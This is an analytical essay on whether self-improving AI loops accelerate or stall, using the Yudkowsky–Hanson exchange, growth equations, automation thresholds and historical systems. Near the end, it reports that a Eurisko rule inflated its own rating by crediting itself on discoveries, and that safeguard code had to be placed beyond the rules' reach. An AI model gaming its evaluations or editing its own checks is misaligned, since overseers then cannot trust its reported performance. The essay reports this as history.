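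In an earlier post, Yudkowsky had estimated that having a computer gave an advantage of about 10 per cent on various kinds of problem. Hanson found this hard to believe, and asked whether Yudkowsky really thought modern computer tools made an office worker only 10 per cent more productive than the tools of 1950 did, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only reinvestable improvement, which goes into tools that can then make still better tools. He said that some good programmers still swore by Emacs, a text editor from the 1970s, and he doubted that computer science would be terribly far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

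The most useful idea in this exchange is reinvestable improvement. A spreadsheet that saves a million accountants an hour a day is very valuable, but almost none of that value returns to the people who improve spreadsheets. Yudkowsky's account of what happened to Engelbart, though, is mostly guesswork. He made up the percentages and admitted to inferring a lot from a single paper. The loss of funding also makes the case a poor test, because a weak loop and an underfunded one look the same from outside.

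The two explanations also have different implications for AI. If Engelbart was held back by the lack of a large community contributing small insights, an isolated AI would be too, unless it could run enough copies of itself to form one. But an AI that can change its own way of thinking would avoid the problem if he was held back because he couldn't improve human brains. The history of one underfunded team isn't enough evidence to decide between the two explanations.

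### Using the chips and running on them

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, tries to illustrate the difference with an example about money. A friend who earns $100,000 a year and usually spends all of it buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, then spends the $500. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but Yudkowsky doesn't count this as recursion because the loop ran once and stopped. His test is to imagine giving the friend another $10,000. If the friend spends it, his future income doesn't change. If he habitually invests half of any money he receives, his income rises, and rises again when he reinvests the interest. Someone who invests only a thousandth of what he receives also has a loop, but one so weak that its effect would take a very long time to notice.

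Yudkowsky then applied the same check to computer chips. Moore's Law, loosely stated, says that computing power doubles about every 18 months. Yudkowsky attributed to a commenter, Tim Tyler, the claim that this progress was "already recursive" because engineers design chips on computers. Tyler objected that he hadn't said it in those words, but he defended the position. Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's engineers suddenly got computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that nobody could copy the technology. He guessed that the next generation of chips might then take 17 months instead of 18. If the engineers had to work on ten-year-old machines, it might take 19.

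This guess implies a tiny elasticity. Ten years of doublings make computers about a hundred times better, and cutting the doubling time from 18 months to 17 makes progress about 6 per cent faster. Averaged over that range, a one per cent improvement in the engineers' computers would speed up chip progress by about 0.01 per cent.

A reader who had worked in Intel's process engineering told Yudkowsky he was wrong. The reader thought progress sped up almost in proportion to computing power, because engineers depend on simulating their designs. Computers from ten years ahead might speed up the design cycle hundreds of times. But fitting more transistors on a chip depends on new manufacturing processes, which take a lot of physical experiment, and the reader conservatively assumed that faster computers wouldn't help there at all. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea engineers relied so heavily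 on simulation.

This evidence is only one former employee's informal remarks, but he had knowledge of the work that Yudkowsky lacked. His account suggests a strong link from computers to chip design and a much weaker one to chip manufacture. The total speedup could still be small, as Yudkowsky guessed, but for a different reason.

The two halves of the thought experiment also measure different things. Taking computers away from chip designers measures how much the designers depend on them, while giving the designers better computers measures amplification. Tyler emphasizes the dependence in his essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, where he points out that no one could design a modern processor without a computer. This dependence doesn't establish amplification, since chip designers also need electricity but wouldn't work faster with more of it.

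For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined engineers who are uploads, human minds simulated in software, and who run on the chips. Everyone else in the economy is an upload too, and robots speed up at the same rate. Each time chips double in speed, the engineers think and work twice as fast. The first doubling takes 18 months. The second also feels like 18 months to the engineers but takes nine by the calendar, and the third takes four and a half. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … never exceeds 36 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years.

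In Yudkowsky's equation, y is the total time the engineers have experienced and t is calendar time. Chip speed grows as e^y and also sets how fast the engineers experience time, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at t = C. If the engineers get each small improvement immediately, instead of waiting for a full doubling, this happens after about 26 months.

He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", and physics doesn't allow infinite computing in finite time. But the scenario passes his check easily. With chips from six doublings ahead, the uploads would work at 64 times human speed. A problem that would stall human researchers for ten years would delay them by less than two months.

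This result depends mostly on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of research. The history of chips can't confirm that assumption, because engineers' brains have always run at the same speed. Calendar time and thinking time have therefore increased together, and the record fits a law based on either one. The next table varies the assumption. In each row, the first doubling takes 18 months, and the engineers' speed doubles with each doubling.

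| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Months for the first four doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 36 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | 72 months |
| Twice as much | 18, 18, 18, 18 | No limit |
| Three times as much | 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 | No limit |

If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, the engineers' extra speed exactly cancels the extra difficulty, and progress is steady. If each takes more than twice as much, progress slows down, even though the engineers are still running on their own chips. So a forecaster can't tell from the structure of the loop alone whether growth will accelerate. Hanson made the same complaint in the comments, saying that in some loops each factor helps the next one grow and growth still doesn't speed up. He also found Yudkowsky's model extremely stark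 compared with even the simplest standard growth models.

### Must a self-improving process stall or run away?

Yudkowsky's broader argument that AI progress would come in jumps rested on several ways in which one improvement can lead to more. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes three of them.

In a cascade, one development opens the way to a different one. Farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts, which led to writing. Farming also fed cities, where some people could spend their whole lives thinking about one subject. People could not repeat the sequence to gain the benefits of writing a second time.

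In a cycle, the output goes back in as input and the same transformation happens again, as in the Chicago nuclear pile. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers, so 57 layers would behave very differently from 56.

An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, such as calculus, which is Yudkowsky's example. One insight often leads to a series of other advances, but it doesn't form a repeatable cycle, since doing what Newton did again wouldn't produce a calculus twice as powerful.

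In the next post, Yudkowsky added recursion, in which the improvements change the improver, as in his older idea of strong self-improvement. Mathematically, output that used to depend on elapsed time now grows at a rate that depends on the output so far. The bond-buying friend makes this change when he starts reinvesting his interest, and so do the engineers when they start using their own chips.

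A system can improve itself repeatedly and still gain little overall. Yudkowsky imagined an optimizing compiler working on its own code. It becomes 20 per cent faster, which gives it time to find a few more savings, so the next version is 24 per cent faster than the original and the one after that is 24.8 per cent faster. The total never passes 25 per cent, because each round adds only a fifth as much as the round before.

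On 1 December 2008 he argued that a complicated process turned on itself should either flatline or "foom", by which he meant make a huge local gain in weeks or hours. He thought an AI was very unlikely to progress at a pace comfortable for people, because that would require diminishing returns of just the right severity. As evidence, he cited the history of brains and technology. Under steady pressure, natural selection had produced better and better brains without any sign of slowing down. Human brains had then stayed much the same while producing technology that grew exponentially or faster. He saw no reasonable way to join these two processes in a circle and get moderate progress.

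Loop strength, the number of units of improvement that each unit leads to in the next round, offers a way to test this. If a round takes three months (Forethought's estimate of the delay in the software loop), then at a loop strength of 2 the gain per round grows about a thousandfold in two and a half years. At 0.5, it shrinks by the same factor in the same time. These are Yudkowsky's two outcomes. But at a loop strength of 1.01, the gain per round takes over 17 years to double, and at 0.99 it takes about 17 years to halve. An observer who watched either process for five years would see steady progress and could hardly tell which would last.

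So the claim holds only if loop strength is far from one, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't establish that. He said he didn't think anyone could solve such equations to describe a real self-improving AI. One of his readers asked to see them worked out with specific numbers before accepting that the explosion was almost inevitable, which seems a fair request. Fermi could predict which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining because he had measured how his materials behaved.

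Loop strength changes as the work goes on, so a value near one is less of a coincidence than it would be for a fixed number picked at random. It rises as a more capable AI finds more improvements per round, and falls as the easy improvements are used up. If the AI's gains dominate, loop strength could rise past one quickly, and Yudkowsky would be right. If the two effects stay close to balance, it could remain near one for years.

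A weak loop can still make progress. In the last row of the table, where each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, loop strength is only about 0.6. The chips still become eight times faster in about seven years, while engineers working at ordinary human speed would need nearly twenty. Yudkowsky might call that flatlining, since the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but the time saved would still matter to a company waiting for faster chips.

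### What past trends already contain

Tyler mainly objected that Yudkowsky had treated engineers as a fixed quantity. An engineer in 2008 had the same kind of brain as one in 1958, but also had simulators, better programming languages, the internet and fifty more years of other people's ideas. Tyler regards people and machines together as the intelligent system improving itself, and he counts the trend in chips as a product of that improvement. In a talk about organizations, he says the same of companies. Their human brains are hard to upgrade, but automation can replace them one at a time.

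He also thought the Intel question was the wrong calculation. New chips might do little for Intel's engineers directly, but they also help the programmers who write Intel's design software, the firms that make its other equipment, and everybody who puts something useful on the internet. A test that improves only one company's computers misses all these indirect effects. This is a good criticism of the thought experiment, and the simple fix is to give the better computers to everyone inside the system boundary.

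The AI researcher John Storrs Hall reached a similar view from the history of his field. His *Self-improving AI* (2007) recounts half a century of attempts to write programs that learn without limit, all of which stalled. He argues that individual people have limits too, because memory is finite and everyone dies. The scientific community doesn't seem to have such limits, and it has improved itself along an exponential trend. Hall takes this as proof that open-ended self-improvement is possible. The example also counts against the view that such processes must either stall or run away, since science has done neither for centuries.

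In an essay for Foresight Institute, *Singularity, part 3* (2009), Hall estimated that about 30,000 people were working on AI and related sciences in the United States, and assumed that their field improved at the pace of Moore's Law. A single AI as good as one researcher would contribute a thirty-thousandth of that improvement. Working alone, it would take about 45,000 years to make the improvement the whole field makes in 18 months. Hall thought the AI would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year.

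Hall then replaced all 30,000 researchers with AIs. Cheaper chips would let the same salaries pay for more of them each year, and he assumed their software would improve about as fast as the chips. Together, these would give the equivalent of about 5 billion researchers within a decade. Hall called this an upper bound, but he got it by adding two steady growth rates and letting neither speed up the other. His calculation therefore assumes that a research force growing more than 160,000-fold would keep improving the field by the same percentage every year. That could be right if research gets harder almost exactly as fast as the research force grows, but Hall doesn't argue that it would. Earlier in the essay, he says that cheap AI labor would push progress above its existing trend.

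Tyler and Hall are right that past trends include the help engineers got from their tools. If each new generation of AI coding assistants speeds up programmers about as much as earlier generations of software did, the trend already contains the effect, and a forecaster who adds it on top counts it twice. For engineers who run on chips, the historical 18 months still includes the help from tools that improve with each generation of chips. But it can't include the effect of the engineers themselves thinking faster, because engineers' thinking speed stayed constant throughout the period when people recorded the trend.

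The trend may also have depended on inputs that grew for outside reasons. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the number of chip engineers doubled every six years while chips doubled every 18 months. Each doubling then took about 19 per cent more engineering time than the last. A team of uploads that couldn't hire would complete its infinite series of doublings in about 44 months instead of 36. The acceleration would vanish only if the number of engineers had doubled as often as the chips. Economists' estimates of returns to hardware research give some evidence of how close actual growth came to that rate.

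Tyler also expected no sudden speedup when people finally leave the loop, because they will leave gradually, reviewing the machines' code less and less often. But a gradual exit doesn't rule out a sudden speedup. If machines do half the work in almost no time, the whole job goes twice as fast. Raising their share from 90 per cent to 95 also doubles the speed. So even if people hand over their tasks at a steady rate, most of the acceleration comes at the end.

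### Pushing on one part

Yudkowsky's check works on any part of a map. We suppose that one part becomes better overnight by a known amount, everywhere inside the boundary, while people's knowledge stays the same. We then look at how much faster the other parts improve, rather than at their output, because a tool can double what a company sells without speeding up anyone's research. Next, we trace the effect around the loop to the part we first improved and compare the improvement that returns with the one we put in. Finally, we ask whether the next improvement would return as much, or whether the part, like the compiler, has already found all the savings it can.

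Hanson asked where Yudkowsky drew the line between a tremendous effect and a merely fractional one. The line for a whole loop falls at a loop strength of one, but a single link has no natural dividing point.

An AI coding assistant can be a good tool even when the loop it belongs to is weak. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that writing code takes 30 per cent of the time needed to develop the next model, and people spend the other 70 per cent choosing what to try and checking the results. If the assistant becomes 10 per cent faster, development as a whole goes about 2.8 per cent faster. If each extra per cent of research speed makes the next assistant half a per cent faster than it would have been, that assistant gains 1.4 per cent from the original 10 per cent improvement. The gain in the following round is only 0.2 per cent.

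The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much of the work still depends on people. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code for Anthropic's AI systems, but that developers had to check it line by line. In June 2026 a researcher who was about to join OpenAI told the magazine that people still decided which part of the code an AI should improve. Like Engelbart's word processor, an AI coding assistant may take over the most visible part of the job and leave much of the slow part to people.

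Now suppose the AI learns to do most of the choosing and checking, so that 90 per cent of development time depends on its speed. The same 10 per cent increase in its speed makes development about 8.9 per cent faster, which in turn makes the next assistant about 4.5 per cent faster. That is three times the earlier gain, but the gains still shrink with each round. For them to grow, each extra per cent of research speed would have to make the next assistant at least 1.12 per cent faster, and further automation cannot bring that figure below one.

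## Calculating whether linked parts grow as one

An analyst can follow a coding assistant released in yearly versions round by round, but a laboratory's software and the chips it runs on both improve every week, so there are no separate rounds to count. In that case it is easier to write an equation for how fast each part improves at its present level, and then work out whether growth speeds up or slows down. As with separate rounds, the dividing line between the two is a loop strength of one.

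### One part improving itself

Let S be the quality of a laboratory's software, measured by algorithmic efficiency. The simplest equation for a part that improves itself is

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

where dS/dt is the amount S gains per unit of time. The number β combines two opposing effects. Better software helps with the work of improving software, which lowers β, but the easy improvements run out, which raises it.

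Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β). Each doubling of S multiplies that rate by 2^(−β), which lowers it if β is positive, leaves it unchanged if β is zero, and raises it if β is negative.

| β | Solution, starting from S = 1 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | The growth rate falls towards zero, though S keeps rising |
| 0 | e^t | The growth rate stays the same |
| −0.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | The growth rate rises, and S becomes infinite at t = 2 |

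Yudkowsky's engineers who run on their own chips fit this equation. For them β is −1 if every doubling takes the same amount of research, 0 if each takes twice as much as the last, and about 0.6 if each takes three times as much. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 − β, which they call the total elasticity, and describe the case where it equals 1 as a knife edge. They note that the elasticity has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so those industries needed more and more research to keep growing steadily.

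World population is a rare case where the third row fitted for a long time. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough doubling times of 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, the last ending in 2000. Each was on average 2.3 times shorter than the one before, which makes β about −1.2. If that had continued, the population would become infinite in about 2031. But population growth had already peaked in the 1960s, as people began having fewer children, so the exponent did not fit the next fifty years, although it had described nearly two thousand years quite well.

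Growth can keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity. If each doubling of S added a fixed amount to the growth rate, instead of multiplying it, S would eventually outgrow any exponential but remain finite on every date. Ord considers this kind of growth important and neglected. The equation above can't represent it, because with a constant β any accelerating growth reaches infinity in a finite time. No real quantity can become infinite, so an infinite result means that growth accelerates until something missing from the model limits it.

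### Adding a second part

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Two sectors are enough to show how this works. Let H be the quality of hardware, measured by how much computing a dollar buys. Then

dS/dt = S^(1−βS) · H^φS

dH/dt = H^(1−βH) · S^φH

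Each part has its own β. The two new numbers, the spillovers, are elasticities that link the parts. If φS is 0.5, hardware that is 1 per cent better makes software improve about half a per cent faster.

To see whether growth accelerates, we need equations for the growth rates themselves. Call them gS and gH. Dividing the first equation by S gives gS = S^(−βS) · H^φS, and the second gives a matching expression for gH. Taking logarithms and differentiating turns these into

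(dgS/dt)/gS = φS·gH − βS·gS

(dgH/dt)/gH = φH·gS − βH·gH

Each left-hand side is the percentage rate at which a growth rate is changing. Hardware growth raises software's growth rate, while software's own growth lowers it because each improvement makes the next one harder. The same is true of hardware with the roles exchanged.

Software growth therefore speeds up only when gH/gS is greater than βS/φS, meaning that hardware is growing fast enough relative to software. Hardware growth speeds up only when gH/gS is less than φH/βH. Both can speed up together only if there is room between those two limits, which requires βS/φS to be smaller than φH/βH. Multiplying out gives the condition

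φS·φH > βS·βH

The product of the spillovers must exceed the product of the diminishing returns. Rewritten as (φS/βS)·(φH/βH) > 1, this is the familiar test of loop strength. When hardware grows steadily at 1 per cent, software growth settles at φS/βS per cent, so each ratio is the long-run strength of one link.

The condition applies only when both βs are positive. A part with a negative β explodes by itself. If both βs are negative, their product is positive, so the inequality can fail even though both parts are exploding.

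### Two pairs on either side of the line

If βS = 0.5 and βH = 0.4, neither part can explode alone. If hardware stops improving, software grows as the square of time, and if software stops improving, hardware grows as time to the power 2.5.

With both spillovers at 0.5, their product is 0.25, which is more than the 0.20 from diminishing returns. Hardware and software then both speed up whenever hardware is growing between 1 and 1.25 times as fast as software. With both spillovers at 0.4, the product is 0.16, which is less than 0.20. Software would speed up only if hardware were growing more than 1.25 times as fast as software, and hardware would speed up only if it were growing more slowly than software, so both cannot speed up at once.

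The same information fits in an interaction matrix, a table showing how strongly the level of each part affects the rate of improvement of every part. For the first pair it is:

| | Software 1% better | Hardware 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Extra speed of software improvement | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Extra speed of hardware improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The entries for a part's effect on itself are 1 − β. Speed here means the amount a part gains per month, so when a part gets 1 per cent better, its monthly gain has to increase by more than 1 per cent for its percentage growth to rise.

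Suppose both parts are 1 per cent better. Adding across each row of the table shows that software then improves 1.0 per cent faster and hardware 1.1 per cent faster. Putting 1.0 and 1.1 back through the table gives 1.05 and 1.16, and another pass gives 1.105 and 1.221. Each pass now multiplies both figures by about 1.05. This factor is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, meaning its largest growth factor. For the second pair, the eigenvalue is about 0.95. Loop strength has different values, 1.25 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second, but the eigenvalue crosses one exactly when loop strength does. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same test to five quantities that build up over time: algorithms, data, and the computing used for training, experiments and running models.

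The pair's long-run path comes from trying a solution. If both parts become infinite at some date T, S might grow as (T − t)^(−p) and H as (T − t)^(−q). Their growth rates are then p/(T − t) and q/(T − t), and the equations for the first pair reduce to

1 = 0.5q − 0.5p

1 = 0.5p − 0.4q

which give p = 18 and q = 20. For the second pair the same method works with ordinary powers of time, and software eventually grows as t^20 and hardware as t^22.5. These exponents are huge because both pairs are close to the threshold. Even the pair whose growth fades does far better than either part would alone.

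Suppose each pair is on its long-run path today, with software growing at a continuous rate of 60 per cent a year. The first pair would then reach infinity in 30 years. The next table compares three ways of forecasting how many times better software will be in ten years.

| Forecaster's treatment of hardware | Spillovers of 0.5 | Spillovers of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 16 | 16 |
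| Keeps growing at today's rate | 640 | 270 |
| Responds to better software | 1,480 | 190 |

A forecaster who assumes hardware stays fixed is badly wrong in both cases. One who extends the hardware trend predicts less than half the correct value for the first pair and about 40 per cent too much for the second. No standard correction works, because the error depends on which side of the line the pair is on.

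### What it means for the parts to be one whole

Analysing the pair as a whole gives one number, the dominant eigenvalue, that determines whether growth speeds up or fades. Both parts end up on a path that depends on both of them, but they don't have to resemble each other or grow at the same speed.

The equations for growth rates show why the path is shared. If hardware lags far behind, progress in software speeds it up, while software slows down for lack of better hardware. If hardware gets far ahead, the opposite happens. From any starting point, the first pair's hardware ends up growing about 1.11 times as fast as its software, and the second pair's about 1.13 times as fast.

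This is also why the first pair reaches infinity together. Software can't reach infinity while hardware is finite, because diminishing returns would slow it down, and the same is true of hardware while software is finite. A forecast that one will reach infinity in 2050 and the other in 2060 contains a mistake.

The second pair is just as much a whole as the first. Its growth fades, but the table shows that a fading pair still needs a joint forecast. People arguing about seed AI often confuse the question of whether parts form a whole with the question of whether their growth explodes.

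Two parts do not form one self-improving whole if only one of them improves the other. Better chips improve weather forecasts, but better weather forecasts do next to nothing for chips. Counting that second spillover as zero makes the product of the two spillovers zero, and the dominant eigenvalue then equals the larger of the two entries for a part's effect on itself. An eigenvalue above one could mean that chips explode alone, which would also drive growth in weather forecasting, or that weather forecasting explodes alone, which would do nothing for chips. So an analyst has to check that every part can affect every other part, directly or through other parts, before interpreting the eigenvalue.

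Elasticities also change. With the βs given above, growth accelerates when two equal spillovers exceed about 0.45, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 turns acceleration into slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some algorithms more than others and so cause temporary "growth spurts". Their example of a low ceiling is how efficiently a program's core routines use a chip. If efficiency is 50 per cent today, it can at most double, and the help it gives to everything else must shrink as it nears the limit. An eigenvalue calculated from last year's elasticities therefore shows where growth would go only if nothing else changed.

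The eigenvalue also doesn't show when growth will take off. If software in the first pair starts out growing at 60 per cent a year and hardware at only 1 per cent, the eigenvalue is still 1.05 and the pair will still explode. But software growth first falls for about 44 years, to roughly 9 per cent a year, before it rises. Someone who watched for a decade would conclude that ideas for improving software were running out, and would be wrong only about the very long run.

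Over short periods the links hardly matter. After one year, the forecaster who extended the hardware trend would be off by about 0.1% for either pair, which is far smaller than any likely error in measuring the elasticities.

### When the parts can be studied separately

Economists faced this problem long before anyone modelled AI research. A study of the wheat market leaves out most of the economy, although everything in the economy affects everything else a little. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, worked out when leaving things out is justified. They studied systems whose parts fall into groups, with strong links within each group and weak links between groups, and called these systems nearly decomposable.

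Their example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out within hours, almost independently of the other rooms. Over several days the rooms then drift towards a common temperature. By then one thermometer per room is enough, because the temperatures of the cubicles in a room change together.

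Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, restates the two theorems behind this. First, if the links between groups are weak enough, an analyst can study each group's short-run behaviour as though the links were absent. Second, even in the long run, when the weak links have had time to act, the quantities inside each group keep roughly the same proportions to one another. The analyst can therefore replace each group with a single quantity and study how those few quantities interact.

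In AI, models and the software tools that help build them form a fast group, and chip designs and factories form a slower one. So even a forecast for 2045 can use one number for software and one for hardware, as the two-part model does, without tracking every tool. Courtois adds that Ando and Franklin Fisher extended the theorems to systems whose links run almost entirely one way. An example would be a laboratory that depends heavily on chips but contributes little to chip design. A forecast can safely ignore that contribution at first, but not indefinitely.

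Weak links can decide the long-run outcome. Suppose the software and hardware groups are each a copy of the fading pair, with spillovers of 0.4 and a dominant eigenvalue of 0.95. Suppose also that every part of each group affects every part of the other with an elasticity of 0.025, a sixteenth of the spillovers within each group. The dominant eigenvalue for all four parts together is then 1.003. An analyst who ignored the weak links would make good forecasts for years but would be wrong about whether growth eventually speeds up.

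The theorems show that some degree of weakness is enough for any accuracy the analyst wants, but they don't establish whether a particular link is weak enough for a particular decade. They are also about linear systems, in which effects add up, and growth equations aren't linear. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, found similar long-run results for one kind of nonlinear system, a model of prices. His results make the approach reasonable for AI but don't prove that it works there. An analyst can check it by solving the equations numerically with and without the weak links.

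### Automation and money

So far this section has treated the spillovers as given numbers. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, they come from automation. A laboratory with better software or chips can run more AI workers on the same budget, and those workers do part of the research.

In a version with no money in it, the supply of AI workers is S·H. Let them do a share fS of the tasks in software research and fH of those in hardware research, while a fixed number of people do the rest. The model turns these shares into elasticities, so 1 per cent more AI workers speeds up software research by fS per cent:

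dS/dt = S^(1−βS) · (S·H)^fS

dH/dt = H^(1−βH) · (S·H)^fH

The βs now count only how much harder ideas get to find, because the help from better AI appears separately. This is the two-part model again. Software's spillover from hardware is fS, and its net diminishing returns are βS − fS. The condition for explosive growth becomes fS·fH > (βS − fS)(βH − fH). Multiplying out the right-hand side, cancelling fS·fH and dividing by βS·βH leaves

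fS/βS + fH/βH > 1

Forethought writes r for 1/β, the number of times a technology doubles when the research effort doubles, and says you can add the r values of different feedback loops. The derivation shows that this works here because both loops pass through the same pool of AI workers. Adding would be wrong for two technologies that only helped each other, because strengths multiply along the links of a single loop.

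Money adds another way round, since AI's earnings help pay for more chips. Paul Luk, an economist at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, gave the full condition when he discussed a draft of the paper. In Luk (2025), in *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”*, it reads, with the letters changed to match those above,

fY + fA·rA/α + fS·rS + fH·rH > 1

Here fY is the share of tasks that AI does in ordinary production, and fA is its share in research that raises economy-wide productivity. Labour's weight in production is α, usually about two thirds. Dividing by α accounts for the extra machines and buildings that a more productive economy can afford. The first two terms are the economic feedback, and the last two are the technological feedback.

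Davidson and colleagues put β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the whole economy. The last two come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that keeping up Moore's Law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That rise is about four doublings, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades or so. Each doubling of researchers therefore came with roughly five doublings of chip density, which gives a β of one fifth, or 0.2. Although the finding is famous as bad news about research, hardware has easily the most favourable β in the model. For the whole economy, a doubling of research brings only about a third of a doubling in productivity.

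With these values the thresholds are easy to reproduce.

| Where AI takes over the same share of tasks | Sum of the returns | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production and all research | About 7.5 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |

Software research is missing from the table because its return is about 1, so automating it alone would require automating all of it and would leave growth right at the threshold. This is a problem for the usual picture of a laboratory rewriting its own code. Software research is the sector where automation is furthest advanced, but it contributes less per task than any other sector except general research. Chips account for most of the effect in the equation.

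In the paper's simulation, which uses trends in AI progress, AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector. Growth becomes infinite within six years. Full automation of software contributes 1 to the sum, which brings it to the threshold. The small amount of automation in the other sectors adds about 0.3 in total, which is enough to exceed it.

Growth also speeds up before the threshold, though unevenly. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, reports that automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Raising that share to 13 per cent would make the rate infinite.

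### How firm the thresholds are

The thresholds are only as reliable as the estimated returns used to calculate them. Luk pointed out that the low threshold for automation everywhere depends mainly on the high return to hardware research. If doubling that research brings two doublings of chips instead of five, this threshold rises from 13 per cent to about 22, and the threshold for hardware research alone rises from 20 per cent to 50.

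There is good reason to doubt the return of 5, because AI would supply only the thinking. Forethought assumes that thinking is 60 per cent of the input, which cuts the return to 3. It doubles that because better chips also allow more capable models, then lowers the result to about 4 because the easy gains have gone. Each step is defensible but imprecise. With a return of 4, the threshold for hardware research alone is 25 per cent.

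The return to software matters more for the six-year result. Forethought's central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, fully automating software and 5 per cent of everything else gives a total of about 0.7, and growth never becomes explosive. Automating 28 per cent of software research would be enough for explosive growth if the return were 3.6, even with no contribution from chips or money. The same simulation could therefore produce a singularity or a temporary boom, depending on where the true value falls in this ninefold range.

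In this model, a share of tasks means the percentage by which work speeds up when there are 1 per cent more AI workers. This can be far less than the share of code that AI writes. The model assumes that the percentage stays the same however many AI workers there are. World Commerce Review explains that this assumption rules out the possibility that slow human tasks hold everything up, which would make each extra AI worker count for less and less. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

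The equations also leave out delays, so a better chip speeds up research as soon as it is discovered, with no factory to build first. Ord argues that infinite growth is harder to achieve than such models suggest, because the time taken to go round the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

Luk's other objection was that the model has no demand side. If people want company or care from human beings, more of their spending will go to services that AI can't provide. He also asked how to reconcile the paper with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by just 0.7 per cent in total over ten years. Much of the gap comes from what each calculation includes. Adding up the savings from using AI in existing jobs leaves out AI's effect on the development of the next AI. Davidson and colleagues focus on that effect, but they have to assume how strong it is.

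## Comparing the method with loops that have been built

Researchers can measure a small program's effect on its own development by running it twice, once with the feedback and once without it, but nobody can do this with an AI company. Several groups have built programs that rewrite their own code, and one group also ran a version in which the improver never changed. Comparing that group's two runs gives a rough figure for loop strength.

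### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that made discoveries by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. One rule was to try generalizing any operation that had often been useful. The program stored its rules in the same format as everything else it worked on, so the rules could also revise one another.

In one case, a rule called H12 had succeeded many times, so another rule triggered an attempt to generalize it. Eurisko changed an "and" in H12's conditions to an "or". It then considered the rule much more often, but the rule was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, which prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions, became permanent.

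Lenat had first tried this in 1976 by applying the rules of an earlier program to each other, with terrible results. Each rule was two blocks of code, many over a page long, and small changes to code of that size nearly always break it. Over the next six years he split the rules into labelled parts of dozens of kinds, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to three and small changes often made sense. Eurisko could eventually add new kinds of part itself, but Lenat did most of the redesign that got the loop working.

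Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game where players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat started it with 146 hand-entered concepts and a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules, which guided the next alterations. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

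This took about 1,300 hours of computing and regular help from Lenat. Every morning he went through the night's results, deleted rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent, though he said neither could have won alone.

For the loop to be strong, better rules would have to make Eurisko better at finding rules. Rules did help it find designs. In a simulation of evolving animals, random mutation got almost nowhere, while rules about which changes belong together brought rapid progress. Rules seem to have helped much less in finding new rules. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, of which 11 were valuable new rules. Lenat regretted that none of the 11 was a powerful rule for set theory or number theory. He also let Eurisko edit its own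 control code to improve it, but every such edit caused bugs.

One new rule in Eurisko quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could also have edited any safeguard he wrote, so to keep the ratings accurate, he had to put a small part of the code where the rules couldn't change it.

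According to LessWrong, EURISKO's code stayed private until Lenat died in 2023, so for four decades outsiders could not rerun it with the rules frozen. It still had a great reputation, and *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* quotes Yudkowsky calling it maybe "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built".

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used a language model in place of hand-written rules. They started with a short program, the improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, uses the model to generate several candidate improvements, and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code, keeping the language model unchanged. They scored each improver by the average score of the programs it produced for a test task, and used the best one from each round as the improver in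 the next.

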